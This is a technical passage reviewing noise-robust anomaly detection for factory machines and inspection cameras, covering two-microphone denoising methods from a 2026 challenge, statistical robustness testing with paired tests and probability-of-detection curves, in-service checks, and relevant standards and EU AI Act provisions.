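*Noise-Aware Reference Denoising for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (Kim, 2026) uses spectral subtraction to clean the near recording before a detector scores it. This method estimates the noise at each frequency from the far recording and subtracts it from the near one.

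The two microphones may record the same noise at different levels, so the software first estimates the ratio between them. For each frequency *k*, it finds a low power level that the near recording exceeds 80% of the time, when the machine should be quiet. It averages this level over the normal training clips and does the same for the far recording. The ratio is

*G*(*k*) = near floor(*k*) ÷ far floor(*k*)

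For a new clip, *G* times the far power *P*_f gives the estimated noise in the near power *P*_n. The software then calculates

cleaned power = max(*P*_n − *a* × *G* × *P*_f, 0.1 × *P*_n)

In the fixed version, *a* is 1.5, so the software subtracts more noise than it estimates. The second term keeps at least a tenth of the near power. An adaptive version subtracts more where noise dominates:

*a* = 3 − log₁₀(*P*_n ÷ (*G* × *P*_f)), limited to between 1 and 4

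Suppose the estimated noise in a band is 10. If the near power is 100, *a* is 2, so the software subtracts 2 × 10 and keeps 80. If the near power is 20, *a* is 2.7, and subtracting 2.7 × 10 would give a negative number, so the software keeps only 2.

If a fault doubles the power in that band from 10 to 20, the software reduces the healthy level to 1 and the faulty level to 2. The fault still raises the band by 3 dB, as it did before cleaning, so the method preserves the fault in such a band but does not make it stand out more.

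An autoencoder then scores the cleaned recording. Kim trained each version ten times from different random starting values because single runs were misleading. One run using only the near microphone scored 62.1% on the development machines, but the average of ten runs was 60.3%. Adaptive subtraction raised that average to 63.7%. Combining the ten networks and adjusting how they calculate anomaly scores raised the result to 65.4%. Several more complicated additions, including a large pretrained audio model, did not reliably improve results across ten runs.

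Kim also tested a "coherence gate", which weakens frequencies where the signals at the two microphones keep a steady relationship, on the assumption that such shared sound is noise. The gate raised the fan's score from 54.1% to 65.5%, but the average over all seven machines stayed at about 60.3%.

### Subtracting the far microphone's features

Residual View makes the subtraction later, after a pretrained network has turned each recording into a list of features. Kim, Sung and colleagues (2026) of LUDO Lab, in *Residual View and Prototype Selection for Noise-Aware Anomalous Sound Detection*, calculate

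*f*_residual = *f*_near − 0.5 × *f*_far

They do this for both normal training clips and new clips, then score each new clip by its distance from the nearest normal training clip. The network needs no further training.

To see why this might help, suppose the near features are the sum of machine and noise features, and the far features contain the same noise but only 0.3 times the machine. Subtracting half of the far features leaves 0.85 of the machine and 0.5 of the noise. Subtracting all of them would remove the noise and leave 0.7 of the machine. Real features do not add up this neatly, because the network processes the combined sound in many nonlinear steps. In tests, subtracting between about 0.25 and 0.75 of the far features helped at most layers of the network. Adding far features generally made detection worse.

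With a factor of 0.5, the official score on the development machines rose from 61.0% to 62.4%. This gain may be slightly overstated because the team chose the factor using the same recordings. Performance on the fan remained close to chance, at 50.1%.

### Learning to recover clean features

Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026), in *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, built a network that learns how to use the far microphone instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The network is built around BEATs, a pretrained audio network. They trained it on simulated rooms filled with other sounds because clean recordings of the contest machines were not available.

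For each training example, their software places a sound from a general audio collection in a virtual room and plays noise from near the room's four corners. It puts one virtual microphone 5 cm from the sound and a second 10 cm to 1 metre from the first. The signal-to-noise ratio at the near microphone varies between −10 and 10 dB.

The original BEATs network processes the clean sound and produces the features that the new network should recover. The new network receives only the two noisy recordings and passes both through the same BEATs layers. After each of the 12 main layers, an added layer compares parts of the near recording with parts of the far one and adjusts the near features. Training changes only the added layers, to reduce the average squared difference between the adjusted features and the clean ones:

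loss = average of (*r* − *r̂*)²

Here *r* stands for the clean features and *r̂* for the network's estimate of them. The training sounds vary widely, so the network has to learn a general rule for using the far recording, and it can then apply that rule to an unfamiliar machine.

To detect faults, the software stores the estimated clean features of normal clips and finds the closest match to a new clip separately for each frequency band, much as Saengthong and Shinozaki's method does. The winning version was also trained further on the contest's normal clips to tell machine types and operating conditions apart. When it combines the moments of a clip, it gives more weight to those farther from the clip's average. The farthest moment gets 16 times the weight of one exactly at the average, which helps preserve a brief click.

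### Why valves improved and fans did not

Fujimura and colleagues compared BEATs with and without the far-microphone layers, using the same scoring method for both, before any training on the contest machines. The table gives the official percentage scores on the development machines.

| Machine | BEATs, near microphone only | With far-microphone layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve (simulated) | 66.6 | 93.3 | +26.8 |
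| Slide rail (simulated) | 63.6 | 65.8 | +2.2 |
| Fan | 52.1 | 53.2 | +1.0 |
| Toy car (simulated) | 57.6 | 58.6 | +1.0 |
| Gearbox (simulated) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Toy car | 57.4 | 57.3 | −0.1 |
| Bearing (simulated) | 62.9 | 62.5 | −0.5 |
| All seven | 60.3 | 63.2 | +2.9 |

Without the valve, the overall gain would be only 0.6 points. Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues later confirmed that the benefit is uneven in *Anomalous Sound Detection Meets Noise-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), where they trained the added layers three times and used a slightly different scoring method. The valve's score rose from 69.7% to 93.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about four points either way. The fan's went from 52.7% to 52.2%, with an interval of almost six points. They write that the method also improves the other machine types, but with BEATs, four of the seven average scores fell slightly.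 The valve result is much better supported, since its score also rose by more than 20 points with two other pretrained networks.

The contest report does not explain why valves and fans differ, but the reason may lie in the sounds they make. Background noise fills the gaps between a valve's short sounds, so removing it can greatly change the clip's features. A fan's steady rush of air resembles many kinds of background noise, so the network may fail to separate the two. This fits the earlier MIMII results, in which valves lost the largest share of their lead as noise increased.

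Simulation may also partly explain the difference, since the valve recordings come from a simulation similar to the one used to train the network, while the fan recordings are real. But it cannot fully explain it, because the gearbox and bearing recordings are also simulated and their results did not improve.

Noise may not be the main reason detectors do poorly on the fan. The baseline's AUROC for the fan was 61.5% in the original condition and 46.9% in the changed one, so healthy clips from the changed condition often scored higher than faulty clips. Detectors can pick up the fan's faults, since two other teams reported AUROCs of 86% and 92% on the same fan, although their systems finished only 37th and 140th in the final test. The coherence gate's gain of 11 points also suggests that the far microphone's signal contains useful information about the fan that MERL's network does not use.

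### When machine sound reaches the far microphone

All three methods depend on the microphones picking up different sounds. If the far microphone also picks up the machine, subtracting that microphone's signal removes part of the machine's sound, including the sound of any fault.

Suppose the machine has a power of 100 at the near microphone and 20 at the far one, and the noise has a power of 10 at both. If the software calculated the ratio from average power, it would get 110 ÷ 30, or about 3.7. Multiplying the far power by this ratio gives 110, so the software would treat the entire near recording as noise. Kim avoids this by using quiet moments. If those moments contain only noise, the ratio is 1 and the noise estimate is 30. That is still three times the true noise, because the far recording contains machine sound. With *a* = 1.5, the software subtracts 45 and keeps 65, well below the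 machine's true power of 100.

A fault loses more power when more of its sound reaches the far microphone. With *G* = 1 and *a* = 1.5, it loses 15% of its power if its far power is a tenth of its near power, and 75% if its far power is half its near power.

Machines that never pause cause a further difficulty, because even their quietest moments contain machine sound. In Kim's measurements of the directly recorded toy car, the typical ratio *G* was 44, so the noise floor was about 16 dB higher at the near microphone than at the far one. Noise from loudspeakers across a room should reach both microphones at more similar levels. The car's own motor may have dominated the noise floor at the near microphone, though different microphone settings could have the same effect.

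Residual View assumes that some of the target sound leaks into the far microphone, which is one reason it subtracts only half of the far features. MERL's network is trained on simulations that include this leakage, but the near microphone is always 5 cm from the source. With the far microphone a metre away, the direct sound there is about 26 dB weaker. In a factory with microphones 50 cm and 1 metre from a machine, the difference would be only 6 dB, and it could be smaller for a large machine, which gives off sound from its whole surface. The teams' contest reports do not test how performance changes with the amount of leakage, so engineers would need to measure this before relying on a second microphone.

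### Practice scores and final scores

Scores on the development machines were also poor predictors of performance on new machines. Each of the three teams entered four systems, and no team's highest scorer in development was its best in the final test.

Systems that scored higher in development did not always score higher in the final. MERL's best development system scored 66.2% in development and 66.0% in the final, while the eventual winner had scored only 64.6% in development. LUDO Lab added a step that selects 128 representative normal clips, which raised its development score from 62.4% to 63.2% but lowered its final score from 60.7% to 59.7%. KATECH's best system in the final blended adaptive subtraction with the coherence gate, and this blend had the lowest development score of KATECH's four entries, 61.4%. The two official baselines also switched order between development and the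 final.

Mkrtchian looked for a better way to choose a detector using only normal recordings. The method sets aside half of the normal clips from each condition, scores them, and measures the difference between the two sets of scores. It selects the detector with the smallest difference, because a single threshold then gives similar false alarm rates in both conditions. A detector that gives every clip the same score could also pass this test despite being useless, so the method first excludes the worst tenth of detectors on the development machines.

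On the 2025 contest data, this measure ranked 45 versions of a detector in nearly the same order as the final test (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The development score had almost no correlation with the final order (0.06). Choosing a version by the new measure raised the final score from 55.8% to 59.3%. However, the evidence for the measure was statistically significant only for 2025, not for 2023 or 2024, and with ten clips from the changed condition, each comparison uses only five of them.

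Balancing the conditions on average may also leave large gaps on individual machines. When Mkrtchian fully adjusted the scores for each condition, the average AUROC gap between the original and the changed condition went from 13.8 points to −1.2, but the typical size of the gap on a single machine fell only from 15.1 to 14.0 points. Gaps in opposite directions cancelled in the average.

### What the contest cannot show about noise

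The contest's changed condition can involve a different speed or load as well as different noise, so any of these could have caused the baseline's much lower AUROC for the toy car in that condition.

The test clips also have no noise-free versions. A detector may miss a sander fault because noise masks it or because the fault barely changes the sander's sound. Only a comparison with the same clip without noise could show which was the cause. The clean recordings supplied in 2025 did not allow this comparison, because they contained only healthy machines and were meant for training. The 2026 task paper gives no signal-to-noise ratios, so readers cannot check whether detectors did worse on noisier clips.

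The ranking doesn't show how much of the winner's ten-point lead over the baseline came from the second microphone. MERL's winning system also has a large pretrained network, extra training and a different scoring method, and the ranking includes no version of it that uses only the near microphone. The development results suggest that the far microphone can help greatly with some machines and hardly at all with others.

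### When the system does not know which machine it hears

The contest labels each clip with the type of machine it contains. In a workshop, a microphone may pick up several machines, and software cannot always identify which one made a sound. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026) measured the effect of withholding the label in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*. For each of five earlier contests, they merged the test clips from all machines and had detectors score them without the machine's name.

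A detector can compare the clip with every known machine *m* and keep the lowest anomaly score:

*s*(*x*) = minₘ *s*ₘ(*x*)

Suppose a faulty pump scores 8 when compared with healthy pumps but 3 when compared with healthy fans, and the alarm threshold is 5. A system given the machine type uses the pump score and raises an alarm. A system without it uses the lowest score and passes the clip as a healthy fan. Taking the lowest score can never raise a clip's score, so at a fixed threshold a missing machine type can cause extra missed detections but not extra false alarms.

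The table shows average performance, which combines AUROC and pAUC, and the share of the lead over random guessing that each detector lost.

| Detector | Machine known | Machine unknown | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to tell machines apart | 70.3% | 69.7% | 3% |
| BEATs features | 68.7% | 67.3% | 8% |
| EAT features | 65.7% | 63.5% | 14% |
| Autoencoder for each machine | 56.7% | 55.4% | 20% |

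Detectors that had learned to tell machines apart had the smallest drop in score when they weren't given the machine's identity, probably because they rarely compared a clip with the wrong machine. Across all the detectors, those that identified machines less accurately tended to have larger drops. However, adjusting distances for how closely the normal examples lie together made BEATs worse at identifying machines but better at finding faults. With this adjustment, it scored 67.3% without the machine's identity, compared with 64.5% for the unadjusted version with it.

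These losses are small, but the test conditions were easier than those in a factory. Each clip contained only one of the known machines, so a detector never had to separate the sounds of two running at once. Wilkinghoff and colleagues name overlapping machines as a problem for future work.

### Learning from the first fault

After a machine fails, engineers can use recordings of the fault to teach a detector which abnormal sounds matter. Lugani and colleagues tested this in the blast-furnace stock house described at the start, using real, unfiltered noise.

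For the retraining, they made several slightly altered copies of each fault clip, for example by shifting it in time or changing its volume. They kept the statistical model of healthy sound fixed and adjusted the network with two penalties:

healthy clip: max(0, score + 20)²

faulty clip: max(0, 500 − score)²

A healthy clip incurs no training penalty if its score is −20 or lower, and a faulty clip incurs none if its score is 500 or higher. The network therefore learns to push the two groups' scores apart. A third term in the loss keeps its reconstruction of healthy sound accurate.

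The pAUC for false alarm rates up to 1% rose from 39.6% to 72.8%. The researchers repeated the test three times, each time training on faults from one machine and testing on the other two.

| Machine that supplied the training faults | Fault recordings used | pAUC before | pAUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 seconds | 45.9% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 220 seconds | 23.3% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 49.7% | 78.7% |

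The detector scored lowest after retraining on machine 2, even though that machine supplied the most recordings. It had also scored lowest on the same two test machines before retraining, so their faults were probably harder to detect. Scores rose by at least 29 points in all three tests, and one minute of fault sound was enough for a large gain.

However, the faults in training and testing were similar, and staff staged them all in the same building. The experiment shows that a detector can learn to recognize a fault on a neighbouring machine, but not that one trained on the sound of a loose plate would find a worn bearing. Lugani and colleagues plan to test more types of fault.

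They also suggest combining decisions from several clips to reduce false alarms further. Suppose the system alerts staff only when at least three of five consecutive clips exceed the threshold. If errors in different clips were independent, the retrained detector's 1% setting would produce about one false alert every 28 hours instead of 36 an hour, and it would still catch about 99% of faults that last for all five clips. Real disturbances often last longer than one clip, though. A truck that takes ten seconds to pass could push all five clips above the threshold and still cause a false alarm.

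## How to test a system's robustness to noise

A factory can test its own system by recording the same parts or machines with and without the noise, a comparison that the contest data do not allow. Non-destructive testing, the search for cracks in aircraft, bridges and pipes without damaging them, already has procedures for such tests. *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a non-binding handbook from the US Department of Defense, describes one for methods such as ultrasound and eddy currents. Much of that procedure also applies to cameras and microphones.

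### Measuring the noise on site

The test starts with a list of everything that could change the picture or recording without changing the part, such as ageing lamps, daylight, vibration, a dusty lens or a nearby compressor. The Department of Defense recommends including as many variables as possible at first and dropping one only when data show it has no significant effect on detection. For systems that produce images, its list includes brightness, contrast and ambient lighting.

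Engineers then measure how much each variable changes over a period that includes night shifts, cleaning days and lamp replacements. They record the measurements in physical units so that the results can be used later. For a camera, they could measure the grey level of a white reference tile and the width in pixels of a blurred edge. For a microphone, they could measure the sound level in each frequency band while the machine is off. If the tile usually stays between 85% and 104% of its normal brightness but once fell to 60%, the test should include all three levels.

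Testing every combination of four kinds of noise at three levels each requires 81 conditions. Changing one kind at a time from the normal condition requires only nine, but it misses combined effects. For example, dim light can make the camera lengthen its exposure, which adds motion blur. The handbook recommends "response surface" designs, which spread a moderate number of test points over the ranges so that engineers can fit a smooth curve to the results. It also advises engineers to involve a statistician before the test, because they can't fix a poor plan after collecting the data.

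### Recording the same items under each condition

Every item in the test set should go through the system under every condition, so that differences between items affect all conditions equally. Running the tests in random order prevents slow changes, such as a lamp warming up, from coinciding with one condition.

The defective parts should resemble real rejects in material, finish and type of defect, and none of them should appear in the training or calibration data. Defects so large that the system always finds them, or so small that it never does, reveal little about where detection starts to fail. The Department of Defense warns that tests tend to include too many large defects because small ones are hard to make.

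Machine faults are harder to repeat. Engineers can record a faulty machine during a quiet period and again while nearby machines run. If the factory is never quiet, they can record the faulty machine elsewhere and add factory noise through loudspeakers or by digital mixing. Digital mixing produces pairs of recordings that differ only in the added noise, but the machine's sound keeps the echoes of the room where they recorded it.

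Engineers can use software to simulate conditions between and beyond those they have recorded. With photographs at 100% and 60% brightness, for example, they can simulate 80% and 40%. They should first simulate 60% and compare the scores with those from the real photographs. In the tests described earlier, some detectors reacted very differently to artificial and photographed shifts, so if the scores do not match closely, engineers should not rely on the simulation at other levels. Results beyond the site's measured range show the safety margin and should go in a separate column.

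Engineers should finalize the model, preprocessing and threshold before looking at any test results. They should set the threshold using normal items that are not in the test. If the factory will recalibrate the system every morning, the test should include that step and follow the same written rule. If the engineers adjust the threshold after seeing the results, they need new items for the next test.

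The report should give missed detections and false alarms separately for each condition, defect type and size, because an average can differ from the result in every one of them. If the system misses 1% of defects in normal light and 25% in glare, and glare affects one image in six, the average miss rate is 5%, which matches neither condition. The handbook gives a similar example, in which pooled data from four engine disks produced a detection curve that matched none of the disks.

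### A worked comparison

Suppose a system inspects 150 defective parts once in clean conditions and once in noise, with these results:

| | Found in noise | Missed in noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clean conditions | 131 | 13 | 144 |
| Missed in clean conditions | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 132 | 18 | 150 |

The miss rate rises from 4.0% to 12.0%. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 1.5% to 8.5% in clean conditions and 7.3% to 18.3% in noise. Their slight overlap is a poor test of whether the rise is due to chance, because the intervals are calculated separately even though both results come from the same parts.

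A paired test uses that fact. The 136 parts with the same result both times give no evidence about whether noise makes detection better or worse. Of the other 14, the system missed 13 only in noise and one only in clean conditions. If noise made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a tossed coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

*p* = 2 × (1 + 14) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 30 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.002

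There is one way for all 14 misses to occur only in noise and 14 ways for exactly 13 of them to do so. The factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. An exact test that treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 150 parts would give a *p* of about 0.02, much weaker evidence from the same number of misses.

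The *p*-value does not measure the size of the effect. The miss rate rose by 8 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 13 points. A second inspection might be enough to deal with the extra misses if the true increase is near 3 points, but the factory would probably need better lighting if it is near 13.

Noise may also cause misses mostly in one type of defect. If 40 of the parts have shallow scratches and account for 10 of the 13 new misses, noise causes a new miss in 25% of those parts (95% interval 13% to 41%) and in 2.7% of the other 110 (0.6% to 7.8%). Testers can run the same paired test on good parts, counting false alarms instead of misses.

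All of this assumes 150 different parts. Taking five photographs of each of 30 parts would give less information, because a scratch that is hard to find in one photograph of a part is usually hard to find in the others.

### How many defective parts are enough

The paired test can give a *p* below 0.05 only if at least six parts change their result, and if exactly six change, they must all change in the same direction (*p* = 0.03). In the example, about 9% of the parts had a new miss in noise. With 75 parts instead of 150, only six or seven on average would have a new miss, so the test could easily fail to confirm a real tripling of the miss rate.

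A claim that the miss rate is low needs more parts. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of testing *n* parts without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The system therefore has to find all 299 defective parts in the test. If the engineers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need 473 defective parts to support the same claim.

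| Claimed miss rate, 95% confidence | Parts needed with no miss | Parts needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to each condition separately. A claim about glare needs 299 defective parts photographed in glare. A factory with only 60 real rejects can support a claim of "below 5%" at best.

Good parts are easier to find than defective ones. The Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many defect-free inspection sites as defective ones, which would be 450 good parts in this example. But even if none of the 450 caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.66%, or 66 false alarms a day on a line that makes 10,000 good parts a day, so high-volume factories should test thousands of good parts.

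### Choosing the measures

Miss and false alarm rates at the frozen threshold are the best estimate of how the system will perform on the production line. Other measures help explain those rates or compare detectors.

| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the scores rank defective items above good ones | Errors caused by the threshold |
| Partial AUC | The same ranking at low false alarm rates | Errors caused by the threshold |
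| AU-PRO | How much of each defective region the system marks | Whether the system rejects the part |
| PG2 | The share of good parts cleared when 2% of defective ones pass | Whether engineers could have set that threshold in advance |
| Mean corruption error | Errors on artificially degraded images, relative to an older network | The noise on site, and the difference between misses and false alarms |
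| Probability-of-detection curve | The chance of finding a defect of a given size | False alarms |

As in the earlier score model, errors that rise while AUROC stays the same point to shifted scores, which recalibration may correct.

To calculate PG2 for 150 defective parts, engineers place the threshold just below the fourth-lowest defective score, so that three parts, or 2%, pass. They then count the good parts that fall below the threshold. The result depends heavily on a few of the least obvious defects, so it can vary widely between small test sets.

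The choice of measure can change which detector looks best. Baitieva and colleagues also report PB2, the share of defective parts a system catches when it wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The table gives percentage results for three of their detectors on the artificially degraded images, with results on unaltered images in brackets.

| Detector | AUROC | PG2 | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 74.4 (91.6) | 14.2 (40.9) | 25.3 (66.5) |
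| MMR | 65.2 (91.2) | 17.3 (44.4) | 5.4 (63.5) |
| RD4AD | 48.6 (90.7) | 2.0 (44.7) | 0.8 (63.8) |

PatchCore is well ahead on AUROC and PB2, but MMR clears slightly more good parts when misses are limited to 2%. Neither would save much work under these conditions, since people would still have to check more than 80% of the good parts. The averages also hide large differences. PatchCore's PG2 fell from 39.0% to 0.7% on the Real-IAD products, but only from 16.5% to 13.0% on VAD.

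Mean corruption error comes from ImageNet-C, a test that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 for networks that classify everyday photographs. The test applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, grain, fog and compression, at five severities each. For each corruption, the tester adds up the network's five error rates and divides the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. If the sums are 165% for the tested network and 350% for AlexNet, the corruption error is 47%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions.

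ImageNet-C made robustness results comparable between research groups, but its score is of little use to a factory. Snow, frost and fog account for a fifth of the score, and it would count a missed crack the same as a false alarm. A factory can still test at several fixed severities, but report the rates of missed defects and false alarms instead of a single score.

### Probability of detection by defect size

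A single miss rate depends on the sizes of the defects in the test set. Non-destructive testing avoids this problem with a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance *p* of finding a defect of size *a*. The usual formula for results recorded as hits and misses is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ log *a*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection. Software chooses the β₀ and β₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) sets out the statistical procedure. The Department of Defense recommends using at least 60 defects, preferably 120. Hit-or-miss data suit noisy inspections. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of stainless-steel welds, where inspectors recognize a flaw by its pattern because signal strength alone is not enough.

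*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to a neural network's results on 239 images of cracks, giving β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858 with crack length in millimetres. The network therefore has a 50% chance of finding a 9 mm crack and a 90% chance of finding one of about 117 mm. A widely used curve for human inspectors, based partly on expert opinion, reaches 90% only at 372 mm, while a curve from an American study of bridge inspectors reaches it at 139 mm.

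The size at which the fitted curve reaches 90% is called a90. It is only an estimate, and with few defects it can be far too low. Engineers therefore calculate a confidence band around the curve and read off a90/95, the size at which the lower edge of the band reaches 90%. In 95% of similar experiments, a90/95 will be larger than the true a90. NASA uses this 90/95 standard when inspecting parts whose fracture could be catastrophic. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) calls the standard best practice but traces its two percentages to an arbitrary choice from the 1970s.

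The comparison with human inspectors needs caution because Kompanets and colleagues tested the network only on cracks that people had already found. Their photographs came from routine inspections, and marks on the steel showed each crack's length. These marks may have helped the network. The network also produced false alarms in 20% of images, which the POD curve does not show. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) compared three detection methods more fairly by first setting each to a false alarm rate of 3%.

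Whether the network or the human inspectors perform better also depends on the mix of crack sizes. Kompanets and colleagues simulated bridges with different mixes and calculated the share of the total crack length that each method would miss. When cracks averaged 37 mm and varied little, the network missed 23% and the American inspectors 43%. When cracks averaged 372 mm, the network missed 3.9% and the inspectors 0.3%, although the American study included no cracks that long.

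Other variables can enter the formula as extra terms. Kompanets and colleagues added image resolution *r*, in pixels per millimetre, and obtained

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −3.446 + 0.881 log *a* + 1.058 log *r*

Halving the resolution from 3 to 1.5 pixels per millimetre raises a90, the shortest crack length that the network can find reliably, from 162 mm to 372 mm. Adding resolution to the formula gave a highly significant improvement.

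A noise level *x* can take the place of resolution. Suppose a test on scratches gives

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −1 + 2 log *a* − *x*

with *a* in pixels. Without noise, a90 is 4.9 pixels. It rises to 8.2 at a noise level of 1 and 13.4 at a level of 2. If the smallest unacceptable scratch is 9 pixels long, detection falls below 90% when the noise level exceeds about 1.2. A cautious factory would calculate the limit from a90/95 and set it lower.

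This formula assumes that a large enough defect is always visible. That is reasonable for grain but not for glare, which can cover a scratch of any length. Engineers can check the assumption by grouping the defects by size and comparing the share found in each group with the share the curve predicts.

### Common faults in robustness tests

Some tests use noise that no working camera would produce. In the steel-surface study described earlier, even the mildest grain was about six times the photon noise of a well-lit pixel. Testers can easily recognize such settings if they state each noise level in the same units as the noise measured on site.

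Researchers also tune systems on the test data, sometimes without noticing. Training a neural network takes many passes through the training data, and performance can peak long before the last one. Many papers use the test images to pick the best pass, which can inflate the result because a pass may score best partly by chance. Picking it with separate validation images is legitimate, and the choice can matter a lot. When Baitieva and colleagues did this on VAD, SimpleNet's AUROC was 82.5% after about 12 passes, compared with 68.4% after a fixed 160.

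Choosing a threshold on the test images poses the same problem. Kompanets and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.01 after plotting misses and false alarms on the images they used for the POD curve. Because the threshold is so low, luck probably had little influence on the choice, but new images would give a more reliable false alarm rate.

A single training run can also mislead, as Kim's ten repetitions of the acoustic autoencoder showed. The network's starting values and the simulated noise are both random, and each needs its own repeats. The paired test above covers neither, because its *p*-value applies only to one trained model and one recording of each part in each condition. That is enough for a factory that will install exactly this model, but not to show that one type of detector is more robust than another.

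When real defects are scarce, researchers may count altered copies as new examples. Kompanets and colleagues shrank each of their 239 images twice so that every resolution group had at least 60 images. The copies help show how resolution affects detection, but they contain no new cracks. Confidence intervals calculated as if the copies were independent will be too narrow.

When 20 harmless conditions are tested at a significance threshold of 0.05, about one would appear harmful by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of conditions corrects for this. The threshold becomes 0.0025, and the result in the worked example would still be significant.

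### Can synthetic faults replace real ones?

In *MIMII-Agent*, Purohit, Nishida and colleagues (2025) tested a way to simulate the sounds of machine faults without recordings of real ones. Software generates a clip of a healthy machine and a short description, such as a bearing at a certain speed. A language model uses the description to pick one of ten sound effects, including squeaking, rattling and hissing, which the software adds to the clip.

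The team trained one autoencoder on healthy sounds from five types of machine, then tested it on 50 synthetic and 50 real faults per machine type. For comparison, they chose effects by simple keyword rules and at random. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Machine | Real faults | Chosen by language model | Chosen by keyword | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 90 | 92 | 78 | 82 |
| Gearbox | 62 | 88 | 72 | 85 |
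| Bearing | 57 | 85 | 70 | 81 |
| Slide rail | 55 | 80 | 67 | 86 |
| Valve | 53 | 78 | 65 | 89 |

The faults generated by the language model ranked the machines in the same order of difficulty as the real faults, which is what Purohit and colleagues set out to show. They recommend synthetic faults only for such relative comparisons. The absolute values would badly mislead an engineer, who would expect a useful detector after seeing 85% for bearings, although it was little better than guessing on real bearing faults.

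Even the matching order is weaker evidence than it seems. With 50 faulty clips, an AUROC near 55% has a standard error of at least four points, so the real results for bearings, slide rails and valves are too close to rank with confidence. The keyword rules produced the same order and an average closer to the real one, so the experiment does not show that a language model is necessary. Random effects nearly reversed the order, which shows that the effects have to suit the machine.

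The generated background may also have made the synthetic faults easier to detect. If the autoencoder, which learned from real recordings, gives high scores to generated sound in general, part of the 85% is due to the generated sound rather than the faults. Scoring generated clips without added faults would show whether this happened, but Purohit and colleagues report no such control.

The study also did not vary the noise level, so it cannot show whether noise makes synthetic faults harder to detect at the same rate as real ones. Until a test confirms that they do, synthetic faults are best used to find weak points, and real defects to estimate the miss rate. A simulated scratch should go into the clean image before the blur and grain, because a scratch added afterwards will be sharper than any the camera could record.

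### Checks in service

A test measures how well the system performs on the day of the test. That performance can change as lamps fade, lenses collect dust and the factory installs new machines, so the system needs regular checks.

Reference parts are the most direct check because engineers already know which ones have defects. The set should include good parts and parts with defects close to the smallest size the system must find, because the system could still detect an obvious defect long after it had begun to miss faint ones. For systems whose signal grows with defect size, the Department of Defense calls for references of at least two sizes.

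Tracking the reference part's score gives an earlier warning than recording only whether the system finds the part. Suppose the score normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and noise lowers it by 1. The average of nine runs has a standard deviation of a third, so the drop is three times the average's standard deviation, even if the score stays above the threshold in every run. Reference parts also wear and get dirty, so the factory should keep a second set in storage for comparison.

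A running machine has no reference part, so engineers could instead play a recording of a fault through a small loudspeaker beside it at a fixed volume. This would test both the microphone and how much background noise masks the fault, though a loudspeaker does not spread sound the way a vibrating machine does.

Input-quality checks examine each image or recording before the detector scores it. For an image, software can measure the brightness of a white tile in the corner, the sharpness of a fixed edge and the share of saturated pixels on the part. For a recording, it can measure the background level in each frequency band and look for clipping, where the sound exceeds the microphone's range. The limits should come from the robustness test, such as the noise level of 1.2 in the scratch example. When an item fails the check, the system should record it again or send it to a person rather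 than pass it as good, because the test has shown that the detector misses defects in those conditions.

Drift alarms monitor many items together. If a system normally flags 28 of every 1,000 parts, chance alone would rarely take the count below 12 or above 44, so a count outside that range is worth investigating. Drift alarms cannot replace tests on reference parts with known defects, because noise that hides defects barely changes the count.

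Good reference parts help identify the cause of an alarm. If their scores rise along with those of the production parts, the imaging has probably changed. If their scores stay the same, it is more likely that the production parts have changed, which may indicate a real manufacturing problem.

### Standards and law

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness, but sets no requirements because it is a technical report. Part 2 (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For example, a proof might show that a network's decision about one image stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than two grey levels. Testing samples can't guarantee this, but the proof covers only the stated range of changes, and the effects of glare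 or a passing truck are hard to specify as such a range. Neither part sets a maximum miss rate for inspection.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. This covers factory noise, but the article prescribes no noise test or numerical limit. Recording miss and false alarm rates under each noise condition would be a sensible way to support a claim of compliance.

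Many inspection systems fall outside Article 15 because they are not high-risk. Under Article 6 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The same applies if the system is itself such a product. Annex III adds other uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Later amendments can change these rules and their starting dates, so companies need to check the current text.

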